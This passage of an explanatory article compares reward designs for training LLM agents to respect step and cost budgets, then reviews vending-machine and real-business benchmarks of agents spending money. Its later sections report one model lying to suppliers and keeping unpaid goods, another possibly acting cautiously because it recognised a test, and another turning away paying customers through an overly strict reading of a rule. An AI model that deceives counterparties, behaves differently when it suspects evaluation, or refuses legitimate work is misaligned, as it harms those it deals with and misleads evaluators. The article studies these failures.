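|---|---|---|---|---|
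| Cut-off | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Zero for overspending | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 for overspending | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Smooth penalty | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| Size penalty | 1 | 0 | 0.90 | −0.10 |
| Learned price | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Learned price plus size penalty | 1 | 0 | 0.40 | −0.60 |

The cut-off gives the third run 0 because it stops the agent after 20 steps, before it solves the task. For the smooth penalty, c is 1.2, σ(0.4) is about 0.60, and the deduction is 2 × 0.60 − 1 = 0.20.

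In the combined design, the size penalty distinguishes small overruns from large ones, which a limit on the chance of an overrun doesn't do. The separate multiplier for each budget keeps the agent from offsetting overspending on small budgets with savings on large ones. But the agent can still overspend often on hard tasks if it rarely does so on easy ones with the same budget.

### What the trained agents did

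Lamb and colleagues compared the designs by calculating, at each budget, how far each method's success within budget fell short of the best method's. The table gives the average shortfall over eight experiments. Each of the two model sizes had four experiments, one for each of the three resources in AppWorld and one in BabyAI.

| Reward design | Average gap to the best method, in percentage points |
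|---|---|
| Learned price plus size penalty | 2.92 |
| Zero for overspending | 3.33 |
| Smooth penalty | 3.82 |
| −1 for overspending | 6.00 |
| Learned price | 7.46 |
| Cut-off | 7.56 |
| Size penalty | 14.01 |

The best designs clearly improved both success within budget and compliance over untrained models and ordinary training. The ranking of the top three is much less certain, because most comparisons use a single training run per method. An engineer could reasonably start with zero reward for overspending, which is the simplest of these designs and has nothing to tune.

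Combining the two penalties worked much better than using either alone. The size penalty is probably too weak by itself. An agent that solves the task with twice its budget still receives 0.5, so it gains by overspending whenever it would otherwise fail.

Some agents also learned to make more tool calls per step when they had fewer steps. In AppWorld, one step can contain several calls, and all agents' instructions included advice to combine them. After ordinary training, the 9B model made about one call per step whatever its budget. The models trained with three of the budget rewards made about 1.9 calls per step when they had 10 steps, and 1.5 to 1.6 when they had 32. When the budget limited the calls themselves, the agents adapted less, and the number of calls depended mainly on how hard the task was.

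In AppWorld, the better agents also handled budgets not used in training. Agents trained on step budgets kept much of their advantage on harder tasks with unfamiliar apps and on ASTRA, a separate set of personal-assistant tasks.

### Why it helped to let training runs overspend

Each of the four runs in the example gets the same return under the cut-off as under zero for overspending, yet the average gap is 7.56 points with the cut-off and 3.33 with zero for overspending. The difference must come from what the agent learns from a run, not from the score it receives.

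The training method runs the same task with the same budget several times and subtracts the group's average return from each run's return. Training then makes runs above the average more likely and runs below it less likely. If overspending earns a return of zero, a run that goes on for 24 steps stays whole in the training data. When another run in the group succeeds within budget, the 24-step run falls below the average, and training discourages its actions, including the last four, which are over budget. If the software cuts the run off at the budget instead, those four steps never happen, so the agent can't learn to avoid them. Every training run then stays within budget because the software stops it, which is no evidence that the agent has learned to stop by itself.

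An agent can also learn from overspending runs how to solve a task that it can't yet solve within its budget. Suppose all four runs in a group take 24 steps and only one succeeds. If overspending runs receive 0, all four get the same reward and the agent learns nothing from the group. With the smooth penalty, the successful run receives 0.80 and the others −0.20, so training favours that run, and the agent can later learn to solve the task in fewer steps. This benefit seems to have been modest in the experiments, because giving overspending runs 0 led to a slightly smaller average gap than the smooth penalty did.

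Overspending in a simulator uses computing time, and the cut-off uses less because it avoids the extra steps. In live bidding, overspending would cost an advertiser money. A bidding agent could therefore be allowed to overspend while learning from simulated days, but on live campaigns it would still need the rule against bids it cannot afford.

### Why the harshest penalty makes agents give up

The penalty of −1 generally produced the best compliance, but its average gap of 6.00 points is nearly twice that of zero for overspending. Lamb and colleagues suggest that it makes the agent hesitate when the budget is nearly gone. The four example runs show how this could happen. If they form one training group, subtracting the average return gives these values:

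| Run | Zero for overspending | −1 for overspending | Smooth penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, 16 steps | +0.75 | +1.25 | +0.60 |
| Failure, 16 steps | −0.25 | +0.25 | −0.40 |
| Success, 24 steps | −0.25 | −0.75 | +0.40 |
| Failure, 24 steps | −0.25 | −0.75 | −0.60 |

When overspending scores −1, the second run has a positive value only because two other runs overspent. Training therefore makes the second run more likely, even though the agent failed.

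The same preference affects the decision to continue. Suppose an agent is close to its limit and can either give up within budget, for a return of 0, or keep trying. If it keeps trying, it succeeds within budget with probability p and otherwise fails 20% over budget. With −1 for overspending, the expected return from trying is:

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

Under the harshest penalty, the agent should therefore give up unless its chance of success is above 50%. The threshold is about 38% with the combined penalty at its highest setting and about 16% with the smooth penalty. If overspending scores zero, any chance of success is worth taking. An agent with a 40% chance would give up under the harshest penalty and lose four successes in every ten such tasks.

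A language-model agent can underspend by giving up in its first step, which complies with every budget but solves nothing. Requiring success within budget rules out such an agent, so it serves the same purpose as a minimum on spending. It is also more sensible than a minimum, which could penalize an agent for solving a task in 8 of its 20 allowed steps.

The harshest penalty had the highest success at 16.1% of budgets, second only to the smooth penalty, which led at 20.1%. It must therefore have fallen far behind at some other budgets. A user who can't enforce a cut-off might still prefer it for its compliance.

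*BAGEN* (2026) found a similar shift toward caution when it trained agents to estimate how much more of their budget they would need. With reinforcement learning alone, the agents answered "impossible" every time, so they first needed supervised training on example answers. A check that used such an estimator to predict how much of the budget the rest of a run would use would stop every task.

### How far these results reach

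No reward design produced perfect compliance at every budget. Lamb and colleagues conclude that a strict budget still needs a cut-off when the agent is in use. The training is still useful because an agent that plans for its budget is less likely to reach the cut-off with the task half done.

All the tasks were simulated, both models came from one family, and each agent managed one resource at a time with a budget that stayed fixed during the task. The experiments also don't separate the effect of the reward from that of the instructions, such as the advice to combine tool calls. None of the resources was money. Spending money involves changing prices and purchases that may turn out badly, and the money can come back as revenue.

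### A year with a vending machine

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* tests how agents manage money by having them run a simulated vending machine for one year, starting with $500. The agent finds suppliers, negotiates by email, orders goods and sets prices. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the score is the final bank balance, averaged over several runs.

Unlike a bidder in an auction, the agent loses money even when it does nothing, because the machine costs $2 a day. An agent that bought nothing would run out of money after 250 days, and the test ends early if the fee stays unpaid for more than ten days in a row. A full year's fees come to $730, which is more than the starting balance, so the agent has to risk money on stock to get through the year. No rule about reserves can therefore guarantee that it will.

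By mid-November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led with $16,484, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with $15,515, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The gap between them is smaller than the $1,074 margin Andon Labs gives for Astra's average. Claude Fable 5.2 leads several general rankings but came twelfth here, with $9,628.

Fable's weak result was partly due to underspending. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Andon Labs' explanation that the model took much less financial risk than others and placed orders too small to earn a bulk discount. It also negotiated badly, paying 40% more for its goods, and had trouble with its memory.

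An agent that spends too little in an auction at least pays less for each conversion, as on the slow day, but an agent that orders too little when there are bulk discounts pays more for each item. Fable's cautious ordering therefore reduced its sales and raised its cost per item. A limit on total spending would not have revealed either problem.

Fable may have been cautious partly because it recognised Vending-Bench and suspected that customer complaints and failing suppliers were traps. Some of the people Mowshowitz quotes think it was right to suspect this, because Andon Labs tells the model that only its bank balance counts but also publishes the model's misconduct. The score is therefore weaker evidence of how Fable would spend a real company's money.

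Earlier models made the opposite mistake. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that GPT-5.1 trusted its suppliers too much. It paid one supplier before receiving the details of the order, and that supplier had gone out of business. The model also bought soda at $2.40 a can. A cap on the price of each item might have stopped the soda purchase, and a rule against paying before the order is confirmed would have stopped the payment to the defunct supplier. Checks on single actions are useful here because one bad payment can take a large share of a $500 budget.

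Small errors can also build up over long runs. Each task in the original *Vending-Bench* (2025) was very simple, but the models of the time still often got worse as the run went on. In the current version, Andon Labs finds that the best models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year and get good prices, either by negotiating persistently or by finding better suppliers.

An agent can also behave badly and still end with a high balance. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Sol earned an average of $14,428, but it lied to suppliers and kept goods it had never paid for. A minimum on the year's result would allow this and might encourage it. A lie to a supplier is a fault in a single action, like placing an ad on a forbidden website.

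The balance also excludes the cost of running the agent. A simulated year cost $104 in model fees with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with GPT-6 Astra. After subtracting these fees, Astra's lead over Sol shrinks from about $1,090 to about $380. An agent that manages money therefore has two budgets, one for what it buys and one for the tokens it uses to decide.

### Fifteen real businesses

Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* repeats the idea with real money. Three models each thought up and ran five small online businesses. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business received $1,000, a bank account and a debit card, and that the agents had no human help. All 15 businesses lost money.

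| Model | Average loss per business | Total sales | Total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $89 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $203 | 11 | $698 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $256 | 1 | $128 |

Astra came first because it spent the least, but an agent that spent nothing would have beaten all three. Astra spent about $65 per business on advertising and turned away paying customers because it read a 24-hour delivery rule too strictly.

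Fable sold the most, but its losses and revenue imply that it spent about $1,711, or $155 per sale, while each sale brought in $63. That resembles the fast day's high cost per conversion, although Fable had spent only about a third of its $5,000. The same model ordered too cautiously in the simulation but advertised heavily here, so its spending seems to depend a good deal on the situation.

Whether Astra's result counts as underspending depends on the value of a sale, as it did on the slow day. If the alternative was to pay $155 for $63 of revenue, saving the money was right. But an owner who wanted a working business didn't get one. New businesses often lose money at first, and a ranking by profit over three days can't distinguish sensible restraint from a failure to try. Five businesses per model are also too few to say much about the models. No business lost more than $503 of its $1,000,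 so the test doesn't show how these agents behave when the money is about to run out.
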